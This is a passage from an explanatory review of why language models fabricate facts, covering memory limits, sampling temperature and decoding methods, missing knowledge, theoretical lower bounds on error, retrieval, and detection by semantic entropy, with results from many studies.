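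Guo and Li (2026) offer another explanation in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*. They agree that "compression causes errors" doesn't explain why models hallucinate when they could simply forget. In their set-up, a model reads a plausible claim and gives it a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to be true. The true claims are random, with no pattern to infer them from, and make up a tiny share of the plausible ones. To rule out ignorance as a cause, Guo and Li assume that the model saw every true claim in training, so any new claim is false. The penalty for a wrong score is logarithmic, so it is very large for confident errors.

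Guo and Li prove that a model short of memory does best by giving every claim either zero or the same high score, with no middling scores for doubtful claims. All true claims get the high score, but so does a fraction *q* of false ones. This strategy needs log₂(1/*q*) bits of memory per fact. With 3 bits per fact, one false claim in eight gets the high score, and with 10 bits about one in a thousand does. No cutoff can separate these false claims from the facts, since their scores are identical.

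Small models trained on 15,145 random strings of letters behaved roughly like this, scoring some false strings as high as true ones. So did a larger pretrained model that Guo and Li trained further on real book numbers (ISBNs). The theorem doesn't rule out Kalai and colleagues' imaginary system with a fixed list of answers, because that system uses enough memory to store the list exactly. Storing the random strings exactly would take about 58 bits per string, but a model with one parameter per string has room for only about 2.

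The theorem shows that confident error can be an efficient use of memory, even with perfect training data. However, it applies to scoring claims, not to writing answers as a chatbot does. Guo and Li also analyse a model that accepts or rejects each claim. Under a stricter rule, that model accepts fewer false claims but rejects more true ones. Limited memory determines how many true claims the model must reject to keep false acceptances at a given level, but developers still choose how cautious it should be.

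### Which facts fail, and does size help?

If compression is to blame, models should lose rare details first, and larger models should lose fewer. Bojie Li's *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) tested both predictions with 1,400 questions whose answers a model can't work out by reasoning, such as the year a museum opened. Li first noticed the pattern when asking successive models about Hackergame, a hacking contest at a Chinese university. In May 2024, GPT-4o knew that the contest existed but made up the names of its challenges, as Chiang would predict. In February 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed 19 real challenges.

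Across 201 models, wrong answers reached 37% to 47% on founding years but stayed below 1% on capitals. Models did better on prominent institutions and places than on obscure ones, but the gap was larger for names than for years. They got the name right 73% of the time for the most prominent and 30% for the most obscure, while for the year the figures were 47% and 26%. Every article about a famous bridge gives its name, but few give its opening year.

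The number of bits in a fact explains much less. A founding year takes about 9 bits whether it belongs to a journal or a town, yet models did better on journals than their prominence would suggest, and much worse on towns. Li's explanation is that citations keep repeating information about journals, while a town's founding date appears in one paragraph of its history. This fits the theory that models compress their training text and keep what appears often, but it fits equally well with the theory that they never learned the facts they get wrong. We can't distinguish the two theories using results from real text, so we need experiments like Wang and colleagues', which control what the model is trained on.

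In Li's study of 93 open models, accuracy rose by about 16 percentage points with each tenfold increase in parameters. Li sorted questions by difficulty partly according to which size of model could answer them, so some of this relationship is built into the test, but SimpleQA scores for ten models show much the same trend. Larger models often train on more text too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size. Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments do isolate it, and in them the amount of knowledge a model stored grew in proportion to its parameters. In Li's study, newer models were no more accurate than older ones of the same size, even though models of a given size have become much better at reasoning.

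The gains are smaller on the questions where models fabricate most. On the most obscure of Li's seven levels, a tenfold increase added only about 2 points, and the best models answered 22% to 28% of the questions. Reasoning before answering helped models on moderately difficult questions but not on the most obscure ones, which makes sense if reasoning can help a model find facts it has stored but can't supply missing ones.

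In Li's results, too, the models that knew more did not always guess less. GPT-4.1 scored 77% overall, slightly above GPT-5. But when it failed on the three hardest levels, it gave a wrong answer rather than declining 98% to 99% of the time. The small versions of GPT-5 gave a wrong answer in only 3% to 4% of their failures. Compression can't explain a gap that wide, and a small model that abstains may well fabricate less than a large one that doesn't.

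### What the explanation encouraged

Developers were enlarging their models well before Chiang's essay because larger ones predicted text better, so his metaphor didn't prompt that growth. The storage measurements also weaken the case for larger models. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that 7 billion parameters could hold more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks, if training stored it there. They also found a cheaper remedy than enlarging the model. When they put a marker, similar to a web page's domain name, in front of the useful text, models learned to prioritize that text, and the damage from junk fell from twentyfold to twofold.

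Chiang preferred quotation. The essay's subtitle, reproduced in getAbstract's *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web*, contrasts OpenAI's paraphrases with Google's quotes. The history of the copier supports this preference, because both remedies protected the original. Xerox's patch eliminated the pattern matching, and in March 2015 Germany's information security office banned the image format involved from archival use. The equivalent for a chatbot is retrieval, and Guo and Li note that their memory limit stops mattering once a model can consult an outside store. The quotation has to come from a real document, though, since a model can invent a source as easily as a date, as LLaMA-2 did with its imaginary paper on detritivores.

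The subtitle was also a timely warning about search, since Microsoft had added a chatbot to its Bing search engine two days before the essay appeared. If ChatGPT is a lossy copy of the web, people who use it in place of a search engine can't tell which details survived. That is a good reason to distrust a chatbot that answers from memory, but a weaker reason to distrust one that searches the web and shows the passage it used. Even when a chatbot answers from memory, the risk depends on the question. Li's figures suggest that it is reasonable to ask a chatbot for the capital of Peru, but not for the date a small Peruvian town was founded.

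## Are fabrications caused by randomness in choosing words?

A language model computes probabilities for the next word, and a separate step picks a word from them. If that step is partly random, it will sometimes pick an unlikely word, which can make a sentence false even when the model gave the right word the highest probability. *Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation* (Lee, Ping and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of Barack Obama's birth year, where drawing "1962" instead of "1961" turns a fact into an error. If such draws cause fabrications, developers can make them less frequent by changing one setting to reduce the randomness, without retraining the model.

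### What temperature does

At each step, the model gives every possible next piece of text a score. Decoding turns the scores into probabilities with the formula

*pᵢ* = exp(*sᵢ*/*T*) / Σ exp(*sⱼ*/*T*)

where *sᵢ* is the score of piece *i*, *T* is the temperature and the sum runs over all the pieces. A low temperature widens the gaps between likely and unlikely pieces, and a high one narrows them. The formula doesn't work at zero, so there the program simply takes the piece with the highest score, a method known as greedy decoding.

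Suppose that, at *T* = 1, a model gives a wrong birthday a probability of 0.40, the right one 0.35, and five other wrong dates 0.05 each. (A real model builds a date from several pieces, but treating it as one choice keeps the sums simple.) Halving the temperature squares each probability and then rescales them to add up to 1. Other temperatures work similarly, with a power of 1/*T*:

| Temperature | Leading wrong date | Right date | Five other wrong dates together |
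|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 27% | 25% | 48% |
| 1 | 40% | 35% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 54% | 42% | 4% |
| 0.2 | 66% | 34% | under 0.1% |
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 helps a little, because the unlikely wrong dates lose most of their share. Lowering it further does harm, and at zero the model gives the wrong date every time. If we swap the two leading dates, so that the right one has a 40% chance at *T* = 1, its chance rises to 54% at *T* = 0.5 and 100% at zero. So a low temperature helps when the model's most probable answer is right, but otherwise it makes the model repeat the same error.

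A temperature of zero is still a sensible default for a calibrated model. In cases like this one, the most probable answer would be right 40% of the time, while a random draw at *T* = 1 would be right only about 30% of the time. But 60% of the answers at zero would be false even without any random choice. And if the model has no information about the birthday and gives all 365 dates the same score, they stay equally likely at any temperature above zero, while at zero the program picks one of them.

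Temperature also affects how often a model abstains. A model asked for a date it doesn't know may either decline or make one up. If it declines 60% of the time at *T* = 1, lowering the temperature will make it decline more often, but if it declines only 40% of the time, lowering the temperature will make it fabricate more often.

Nucleus sampling, also called top-*p*, limits the randomness differently, by drawing only from the smallest set of likely pieces whose probabilities add up to at least *p*. In the original example, *p* = 0.7 keeps the two leading dates and discards the other five. The wrong date then has a 53% chance of being drawn.

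### "Set the temperature to zero"

Companies that sell language models recommend low temperatures for factual work. OpenAI's help page says that "the temperature of 0 is best" for most factual uses, but adds that randomness is not the same as "truthfulness". *Temperature*, a guide from the developer Cohere, recommends lower settings for tasks with a "correct" answer and links higher ones to "less grounding". NetDocuments' *Model Temperature* advises lawyers to usually choose the lowest setting, because legal work depends on consistency and logic.

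The GDELT Project, which monitors world news, complains in *Understanding Hallucination In LLMs* that many guides promise more, presenting zero temperature as a way to eliminate hallucination. It says even top consulting firms have told clients that combining zero temperature with a document search would do this. The project argues that zero temperature often makes hallucination worse by trapping the model in likely but irrelevant phrases, though it gives no measurements for this either.

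The idea also reached medicine. *Would Temperature Control Help Against ChatGPT's Hallucinations?* (Mesko, 2024) describes a review of 120 articles on generative AI in health that listed temperature control among the solutions to hallucination. OpenAI offered a temperature slider in its playground, but not in ordinary ChatGPT. Mesko's team typed "Set your answer's temperature to 0.1" into the chat and still got hallucinated or useless answers. The instruction changed only the model's input, not the temperature, which is a setting in the decoding program.

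Little research supported any of these recommendations. Renze and Guven (2024) point out in *The Effect of Sampling Temperature on Problem Solving in Large Language Models* that prompting guides rarely cited evidence. OpenAI changed the default temperature from 0.7 for GPT-3.5 to 1.0 for GPT-4 without explaining why, and its GPT-4 technical report describes the temperatures used in testing as a "best-guess".

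### Better ways to pick words

Lee and colleagues had already measured how much randomness affects errors when a model writes freely. They gave models the start of a text and counted the names and similar details in the continuation that did not appear in the relevant Wikipedia article. This method can count a true detail as an error if the article omits it, but its results agreed fairly well with an expert's fact-checking. Their largest model, with 530 billion parameters, had an error rate of 33% with nucleus sampling (*p* = 0.9) and 21% with greedy decoding.

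In this test, randomness accounted for over a third of the errors, and the rest occurred even without it. With greedy decoding, the model attributed the novel behind the film *The Best of Me* to Gayle Forman instead of Nicholas Sparks, who writes similar books. It also wrongly described Samuel Witwer's father as a Lutheran minister. Greedy decoding got stuck repeating itself in 16% of continuations, compared with 0.1% for nucleus sampling.

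Lee and colleagues wanted the accuracy of greedy decoding without the repetition. They reasoned that the start of a sentence can go many ways and remain true, but "Samuel Witwer's father is a" leaves few true endings. Their method, factual-nucleus sampling, therefore reduces *p* as each sentence goes on. For the piece at position *t* in the sentence, it uses

*pₜ* = max(*ω*, *p* · *λ*ᵗ⁻¹)

where *λ* sets how fast the randomness shrinks and *ω* is a minimum. With *p* = 0.9, *λ* = 0.9 and *ω* = 0.3, the first piece comes from the top 90% of the probability and the second from the top 81%. The limit reaches its minimum of 30% at the twelfth piece, then returns to 90% when a new sentence starts. In a model with 1.3 billion parameters, these settings produced 42% errors, against 52% for nucleus sampling and 40% for greedy decoding, with much less repetition than greedy decoding.

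Further training helped more. Lee and colleagues trained the models on Wikipedia with the article's title in front of each sentence, so that a sentence beginning "He served as a senator" kept its link to a person. They also concentrated the training on the second half of each sentence. In the largest model, this training cut errors from 33% to 18% with ordinary nucleus sampling, and switching to factual-nucleus sampling then reduced them to 14.5%.

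*DoLa* (Chuang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) changed the scores used to choose words without changing how random the choice is. A language model processes text in a stack of layers, and researchers can read a provisional prediction from any of them. When a model has to name the capital of Washington State, the probability of "Seattle" stays similar throughout the stack, while that of "Olympia", the right answer, grows in the later layers. DoLa favours words that gain probability between an early layer and the last one, scoring each by log(*q*_last/*q*_early). It rules out any word with less than a tenth of the last layer's top probability, so that a nonsense word isn't chosen just because its probability rose from almost nothing.

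On TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions, DoLa raised the share of answers that were both true and informative by 12 to 17 percentage points in four LLaMA models. Some of that gain came from answering more often. LLaMA-33B's refusals fell from 38% to 8%. The test counts refusals as truthful, so the drop in the model's truthful replies from 62.5% to 56.4% means it gave more false answers with DoLa. LLaMA-7B had rarely refused before DoLa was applied, and its share of truthful replies rose from 30% to 42%.

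DoLa can draw out a fact that the model has stored but not put first. It can't supply one that the model never learned.

### Tests of temperature

Renze and Guven gave nine models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, a multiple-choice exam of 100 questions in subjects such as science, law and medicine. Each model tried each question ten times at temperatures from 0 to 1. Accuracy did not change significantly with temperature for any of them, nor for GPT-3.5 on an exam of 1,000 questions (*p* = 0.40). Above a temperature of 1, GPT-3.5 deteriorated quickly, and by about 1.6 its text was incoherent and its accuracy was zero.

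The averages could stay stable even if results on individual questions changed a lot. In the two subjects where Renze and Guven did detect a difference, a type of logic puzzle and school mathematics, the model at temperature zero got each question either right on every attempt or wrong on every attempt. At higher temperatures, it got the same question right on some attempts and wrong on others. Gains on some questions roughly cancelled losses on others, as we would expect from the birthday example. But a multiple-choice exam is a poor test of fabrication, since the model picks from a list and can't invent an answer.

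Later tests that did involve recalling facts found more harm from high temperatures. In *From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness* (2025), accuracy fell as temperature rose in every model and on every dataset. Small Llama models lost over 60% of their accuracy in some cases, while GPT-4o-mini and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model lost less. *Can Hallucinations Help?* (2025) reports that Llama-3.1-8B's descriptions of molecules became less factually consistent as the temperature rose from 0.1 to 0.9. A likely reason is that smaller models give more probability to wrong answers, and a high temperature increases it further.

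The largest test so far suggests a smaller effect. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026) tested 35 open models at temperatures of 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1, with eight runs at each. Roig generated the documents from a database of invented facts so that software could mark every answer exactly. Some questions were about people or things that appeared nowhere in the documents, so any specific answer to them was a fabrication.

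Across 90 combinations of model, document length and hardware, a temperature of zero gave the best overall accuracy in 60%. Fabrication was lowest at zero in 47% of the combinations and at one of the three higher temperatures in the other 53%. Roig concludes that setting the temperature to zero can increase hallucination for most models, but this is too strong, because zero would have come first only about a quarter of the time if temperature made no difference.

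Temperature mattered much less than the choice of model. With the shortest documents, the best and worst models differed by more than 70 percentage points in overall accuracy, while the best and worst temperatures for a given model typically differed by about 2 points. With long documents, GLM 4.7 failed to finish 2.6% of its replies at a temperature of 0, apparently because it got stuck in a loop, but only 0.05% at a temperature of 1.

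Two smaller studies from 2026 are consistent with this. In *Evaluation of Contextual Understanding in Large Language Models*, most models' faithfulness to a supplied text barely changed between temperatures 0 and 1. The exception was Falcon-7B, an older small model, whose answers' similarity to the reference answers on one dataset fell from 0.60 to 0.47. In *Grounded Optimization*, GPT-4.1-nano rewrote personal documents. Without safeguards, detected errors fell slightly as the temperature rose, from 2.5 per document to 1.8, but they varied so much between documents that the drop may be due to chance.

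Very high temperatures clearly cause errors, especially in small models. Within the usual range, lowering the temperature can modestly improve recall. *Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026), a paper on reducing hallucinations in industry, doesn't count lowering the temperature as a remedy, because it can't correct missing or wrong knowledge in the model.

### The same answer every time

A low temperature does make answers more repeatable, but even zero doesn't guarantee identical ones, contrary to Cohere's guide. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at zero temperature. It got 80 different replies, all identical for the first 102 pieces of text. They first differed at Feynman's birthplace, where 992 of the 1,000 replies continued with "Queens, New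 York" and eight with "New York City". Both are true, since Queens is part of the city, so this difference did not involve fabrication.

Rounding can change which word a model chooses. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of a sum can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server handles requests from many users in batches, and the batch size affects the order in which it adds numbers. The differences are usually tiny, but they matter when two words are nearly tied. Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic CHAOS*, imagine a recipe that continues with "eggs" at a probability of 0.500 or "butter" at 0.499. A rounding difference can make "butter" the more probable word, and the rest of the text then follows from it.

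Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected them, and all 1,000 replies were identical. In a separate speed test, the rewritten version took 42 seconds to do a job that normally took 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes adding the method to SGLang, a program for running language models.

Messina and Scotta (2026), in *Introducing Background Temperature to Characterise Hidden Randomness in Large Language Models*, estimated how much hidden randomness commercial services have. They set each service's temperature to zero, repeated each question 100 times and recorded how often the replies matched. Then they looked for the temperature at which two small, stable reference models varied by the same amount. Their estimates were 0.075 for GPT-4.1-nano, 0.065 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 0.015 for Grok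 3 Mini and zero for Claude Sonnet 4. These figures are rough, partly because the two reference models produced different estimates (0.05 and 0.10 for GPT-4.1-nano). A little hidden randomness can matter when two answers are fairly close in probability. In the birthday example, the right date would appear in about 14% of replies at a temperature of 0.075, almost never at 0.015 and never at exactly zero.

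Repeatable replies make it easier to find bugs and audit a system, but they are no more likely to be true. With the Thinking Machines fix, if the birthday a model rates most likely is wrong, the model will give that birthday 1,000 times out of 1,000. The software blog zansara recommends a workaround, saving the first reply and reusing it whenever the same question comes up, but this also repeats any error in that reply.

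Joshi and colleagues object to making identical output the goal, because a single fixed reply hides how uncertain the model was. They are right about that danger, but anyone can still raise the temperature and draw several answers after rounding effects are removed.

### Using variation to catch guesses

Sampling several answers to the same question can reveal a guess. According to *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026), the 2023 method SelfCheckGPT samples several replies and checks them for contradictions, on the assumption that a model's replies are more consistent when it has learned the answer. Comparing replies is difficult because the same answer can be worded differently, as with "15 June" and "June 15th".

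Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, published in *Nature*, solved this by measuring disagreement between meanings. A program samples several answers to the same question. A second language model then checks which of them imply each other, and the program groups those together. *HalluScan* (2026) gives a simple version of the final calculation:

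*H* = −Σ *pₖ* log *pₖ*

where *pₖ* is the share of answers in group *k*. If all the answers mean the same thing, *H* is zero. DeepSeek-V3's three different birthdays for Kalai would form three groups with a third of the answers each. That gives *H* = log 3, the highest possible value for three answers, so the method would correctly flag the birthday as a guess.

Checking for fabrications by comparing samples is compatible with a low temperature for the answer the user sees. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) describes a set-up in which the model gives its main answer at temperature zero and generates the comparison samples at a high temperature. But making the samples more random doesn't necessarily improve the check. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) tried temperatures from 0.3 to 1.2 and found no consistent improvement, because some of the extra variation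 was unrelated to errors.

Farquhar and colleagues claim to detect only "confabulations", meaning wrong answers that are also arbitrary. A model that consistently gives the same wrong answer will pass their check. In *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026), a Llama model with 8 billion parameters answered each question ten times, and for about 12% of its hallucinations all ten replies were identical. The paper proposes training models to vary their answers more when they are uncertain, whereas the advice about temperature is meant to make answers vary less.

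Popular misconceptions are even harder for semantic entropy to detect. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested it on TruthfulQA with five samples per question. It scored 0.58 at separating right answers from wrong ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Detectors that read the model's internal activity scored between 0.77 and 0.92, and they don't need several answers to every question. Researchers have also trained similar detectors to estimate semantic entropy itself.

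*Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) examines a related measure, how spread out a model's word probabilities are as it writes, and finds that it can't distinguish a confident "I don't know" from a confident correct answer. On questions about citations, the signal was reversed.

Comparing samples is therefore useful as a warning, but agreement doesn't prove that an answer is true. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* recommends that hospitals use semantic entropy as a safety gate to hold back answers on which a system's samples disagree. It also recommends having the model answer from approved documents, which could help with the stable errors that the gate lets through.

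## Do models fabricate because they lack the facts?

Some fabricated answers stay the same no matter how many times someone asks the question. One possible reason is that the model never learned the right answer, so no method of choosing words could have produced it. If so, the remedy is to supply the fact, either by training the model on more text or by giving it a document to read.

News makes a good test because a model can't have read about an event that happened after its training ended. Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026), in *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, built 200 questions from articles published on 17 and 18 November 2025. For example, a model had to name the precious metal that fell by 3,900 rupees per 10 grams in one day in New Delhi. Another 200 questions on similar themes had widely known answers. Every question offered four answers plus the option "not enough information".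 Without web search, five fairly small commercial models got at least 98.5% of the general questions right, but only 19% to 39% of the news questions.

However, most of the failures on news were abstentions. The models chose "not enough information" on 43% to 77% of the news questions and gave a wrong answer on only about 5% to 18%. When they gave an answer, it was right 69% to 79% of the time, which means many answers must have been easy to infer from the wording or earlier events. Including "not enough information" as an option probably helped, because it made clear that the models didn't have to answer.

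Models also make more mistakes about rare facts. In Li's tests on museums and towns, they did worse on obscure places than on prominent ones. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) cites similar results for subjects without a Wikipedia page. When Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, each gave a different wrong title and a wrong year (2002, 2005 and 2007, when the correct year is 2001). Large models seldom make such mistakes about Einstein, whose birthday and dissertation appear in many places.

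Errors don't always rise as facts get rarer, and the riskiest questions may be those on which a model knows a little. Fan and colleagues asked models the same questions about real but obscure artworks and research papers and about ones they had invented. Models abstained more often on the invented ones, even though the training text contained nothing about them. Fan and colleagues suspect that an obscure real work leaves a few traces in the training text, enough to make a guess seem worthwhile. But models don't always abstain when a name is invented. In the microbe test, about a third of the replies classified species that don't exist.

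### A lower limit on errors

Kalai and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a base model must make errors even if every statement in its training text is true.

The proof compares writing with judging. Imagine a test made up of plausible statements, half of them true statements drawn from the training distribution and half of them false statements picked at random. Any language model can take this test. If there are *E* possible false statements, we accept a statement as true when the model gives it a probability above 1/*E*, and otherwise reject it. Kalai and colleagues show that

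error rate when writing ≥ 2 · (error rate when judging) − *V*/*E* − *δ*

where *V* is the number of possible true statements and *δ* measures how far the model is from being calibrated at that threshold. For most questions of fact there are far more wrong answers than right ones, so *V*/*E* is tiny, and pretraining tends to make *δ* small.

The judge can make two kinds of mistake. If it accepts a false statement, the model has given that statement a probability above 1/*E* and will sometimes write it. If it rejects a true statement, the model has given that statement too little probability. In a calibrated model, the statements below the threshold must still have the right total probability, so the false ones get the probability that the true ones lack. Both kinds of mistake therefore lead the model to write false statements. The factor of 2 appears because each kind can occur in only half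 of the test.

For a single birthday, a model with no information gives each date a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364. It therefore rejects every date, including the right one, and gets half of the test wrong. The formula then gives a lower limit on the error rate of 2 × 50% − 1/364, or about 99.7%. If the model names a date at random, its actual error rate is 364/365, also about 99.7%.

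For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, Kalai and colleagues derive a minimum hallucination rate that depends on the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once, they expect a base model to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts.

Alan Turing devised a way to use the items seen only once in a sample to estimate how much the sample has missed. Suppose a birdwatcher has recorded 100 birds, and 20 of them belong to species recorded only once. The chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is then roughly 20%. In the same way, the share of facts seen once in the training text is an estimate of how often a question will concern a fact that isn't there. The limit therefore applies even if a model remembers every fact it has read once.

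The full version for birthdays is

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*

where *N* is the number of birthday statements in the training text and *s* is the share of them about people whose birthday appears nowhere else. It holds with a probability of at least 99%. The third term can be large. With *s* at 20%, perfect calibration and a million birthday statements, the guaranteed error rate is only about 8%, but with 100 million statements it is about 18%. Kalai and colleagues also describe a training method that produces a calibrated model whose error rate barely exceeds *s* when *N* is large, so nobody could prove a much higher limit.

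The proof depends on several assumptions. The right answers must be random and unrelated to one another, which is reasonable for birthdays but not for nationalities, for example, since a surname gives a clue. There must be only one way to write each answer. Users must also ask about people in the same proportions as the training text mentions them. The error rate could be far lower than *s* if they mostly ask about celebrities, or far higher if they mostly ask about their neighbours.

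The most important condition for the limit is that the model is calibrated. A model that replies "I don't know" to everything makes no errors, but it is badly calibrated as a model of its training text, so the limit doesn't apply to it. The result therefore explains why base models make errors, but not why finished assistants still do, which the argument about scoring is meant to explain.

More training text would help only if it included the missing facts. More articles about Einstein would lower *s*, but the model still couldn't learn a birthday that nobody has published.

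### False statements in the training text

Models also copy false statements from their training text. Kalai and colleagues call this "garbage in, garbage out" and expect it to push error rates above the minimum they derived. Their proof assumes training text without false statements, to show that errors would arise anyway. Cleaning the training text would therefore stop a model from copying a popular myth, but the model would still lack any birthday that the text never mentioned.

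Post-training already reduces some copied errors, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. These are easier to correct than invented birthdays, because a widespread myth is a single error that developers can find, while invented birthdays differ from person to person.

A statement can also become false after training, for example when a minister resigns. Fan and colleagues treat outdated or skewed training data as a separate problem from hallucination, because the model is repeating what it learned. This distinction helps in choosing a remedy. A newer document fixes an outdated answer, but a search for a popular myth may return the same false claim the model learned in training.

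### How retrieval can fail

The usual remedy for missing facts is retrieval. Earlier research cited by Pathirage and Srijomkwan found that retrieval helps most with rare and fast-changing facts.

The model decides whether to search, unless the developer makes it search every time. To search, it writes a query, a search engine returns pages, and software adds the most relevant passages to the input. The model then writes an answer from those passages and what it learned in training, often with links to its sources.

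Pathirage and Srijomkwan tested the first step by giving the five models their makers' search tools and letting them choose when to search. The results for the news questions are below, with the shares of wrong answers calculated from the reported accuracy and abstention figures.

| Model | Right, no search | Right, with search | Wrong, no search | Wrong, with search |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5 mini | 37% | 83% | 14% | 3% |
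| Grok 4 Fast | 24% | 83% | 7% | 1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32% | 59% | 9% | 8% |
| Mistral Small | 39% | 42% | 18% | 11% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 19% | 26% | 5% | 4% |

Mistral Small's search tool worked well, but the model used it on only 39 of 191 news questions, getting 38 of those right. On 90 of the other 152, it answered that it lacked enough information, though a search would probably have found it. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on at least 90% of the news questions and on only two of the 200 general ones.

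Even these two models relied partly on the wording of the question. About 58% of the news questions contained a clue such as a year or the word "recent". Both models scored 0.83 to 0.85 on questions with a clue and 0.57 to 0.58 on the rest, on a scale from −1 to 1 that rewards searching and then answering correctly. If a user asks about a recent event without saying it is recent, the model may answer from memory.

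The comparison between products is rough. Most of the models were told to search only for current information or obscure facts they didn't know, but a programming error left out this instruction for GPT-5 mini. The software that extracted Claude's answers may also have caused some of its abstentions. Mistral Small's results are better evidence because they differ so much with and without a search.

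How much search helps depends on what it finds and how the model uses it. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) tested five Qwen3 models on finding and correcting hallucinations in text, with and without web search results. Search helped consistently, though the stronger models gained little. The weaker ones gained more but could still do worse than the best models did without search. The paper attributes these limits to incomplete, noisy or poorly matched search results, and to weaker models' difficulty in picking out the useful parts.

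Search can also bring in unreliable pages. *WildSEEK* (Ceron, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) used ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check to judge the sources that three models found for factual questions. Of the informational sources GPT-5.4 found, 77% had a high credibility rating, compared with 67% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 63% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The ratings cover only Western sources and apply to whole sites, so a low rating doesn't mean a particular page was wrong.

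Finally, a model can find the right source and misreport it. Fan and colleagues describe a model that cited the paper introducing SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions, and wrote that the test covers "time-sensitive knowledge". But SimpleQA consists of questions whose answers should not change over time. The citation is correct, so a reader who only checked that the link worked would miss the error.

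### What search changes

Search removes most errors on short factual questions. Fan and colleagues report that a version of GPT-4o with search got 90% of SimpleQA right, and that GPT-5 with reasoning and search got 95.1%. An estimated 3% of the test's own answers are wrong, which leaves little room to improve. Without search, o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini got less than a quarter right, and their smaller size is unlikely to account for the whole gap.

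The gains also extend to some longer answers. The FActScore test breaks a text into single claims and checks each one against a reliable source. In August 2025, OpenAI reported error rates on this test from 3.7% to 37.7% for seven models without web browsing. GPT-5 with reasoning had an error rate of 3.7% without browsing and 1.0% with it. All five models in the browsing comparison stayed below 6%.

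Fan and colleagues designed a harder test, with 950 opening questions about legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and computer code. Another model played the user and asked two follow-up questions in each conversation. The model under test had to cite a source for each factual claim, except in the coding tasks. An automatic judge looked up each source and read the full text where it could. A claim counted as a hallucination if the source didn't exist or didn't support it. In the coding tasks, a whole response counted as a hallucination if it used a package or function that didn't exist.

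| Subject | GPT-5.2, no search | GPT-5.2, with search | Claude Opus 4.5, no search | Claude Opus 4.5, with search |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Legal cases | 33.5% | 35.6% | 44.8% | 33.0% |
| Research papers | 75.3% | 52.6% | 84.0% | 29.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 74.0% | 48.8% | 85.6% | 29.2% |
| Coding | 32.2% | 15.8% | 25.7% | 29.0% |
| Average | 53.8% | 38.2% | 60.0% | 30.2% |

These rates count a true claim with the wrong citation as a hallucination, so they don't measure how often the models make false statements. The judge also agreed with human annotators on whether a source supported a claim in only about 88% of cases. But the same judge was used with search on and off, so the comparison is still informative. Search roughly halved the average rate for Opus 4.5 and cut it by more than a quarter for GPT-5.2.

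Most of the legal questions came from *Hallucination-Free?*, a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues of leading AI legal research tools. GPT-5.2 did no better on the legal questions with search than without it. A specialist legal database might do better than the open web, but a law firm shouldn't assume that adding search to a model makes its citations reliable.

The results for research papers help explain why so many errors remain. Without search, 28% of GPT-5.2's claims and 39% of Opus 4.5's had a faulty reference. With search, these figures fell to 6% and 7%. So search prevented most citations of imaginary papers, the kind of fabrication that missing facts explain best. Claims that the cited paper didn't support remained much more common, though they fell from 74% to 52% for GPT-5.2 and from 84% to 30% for Opus 4.5.

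Fan and colleagues point out that many papers are available mainly as PDF files, which the models couldn't open from the links they found. A model could confirm that a paper existed without being able to read it, so it still lacked the details but supplied them anyway. Opus 4.5 cited encyclopedias more often and GPT-5.2 cited research papers more often, which probably explains much of the difference between them.

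On questions that required citations, models hallucinated more in later turns of a conversation. Between 3% and 20% of the wrong references in a first answer came up again later, when they were already part of the input and a model could use them like any other information.

Search made much less difference to the questions people ordinarily ask. Ceron and colleagues collected 3,077 requests for information from real conversations with chatbots, including 1,162 that needed only a factual answer, such as "Foods high in protein". An automatic fact-checker then scored the answers to the factual questions:

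| Model | Factuality, no search | Factuality, with search |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.890 | 0.896 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.878 | 0.852 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.867 | 0.916 |

Only Gemini's improvement was statistically significant. Ceron and colleagues had expected search to improve factuality for every model, and they suggest that smaller models may benefit more from it.

Their result is compatible with the large gains on SimpleQA. Many web pages list foods that are high in protein, so a good model can already name them and search adds little. The fact-checker may also have hidden some improvement, because it relied on a search service that, as Fan and colleagues warn, returns short extracts and can miss evidence further down a page. It could therefore have marked a true but detailed claim as unsupported whether or not the model had searched.

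The same paper cites studies in which people trusted answers more when the system had searched the web. That trust makes more sense for an obscure date, where search helps a great deal, than for a summary of a research paper, where half the claims may have no support in the source.

In OpenAI's summary of their paper, Kalai and colleagues conclude that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions have no answer that any search could find. A model can avoid fabricating answers to those questions only by abstaining.

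### When the model knows the facts

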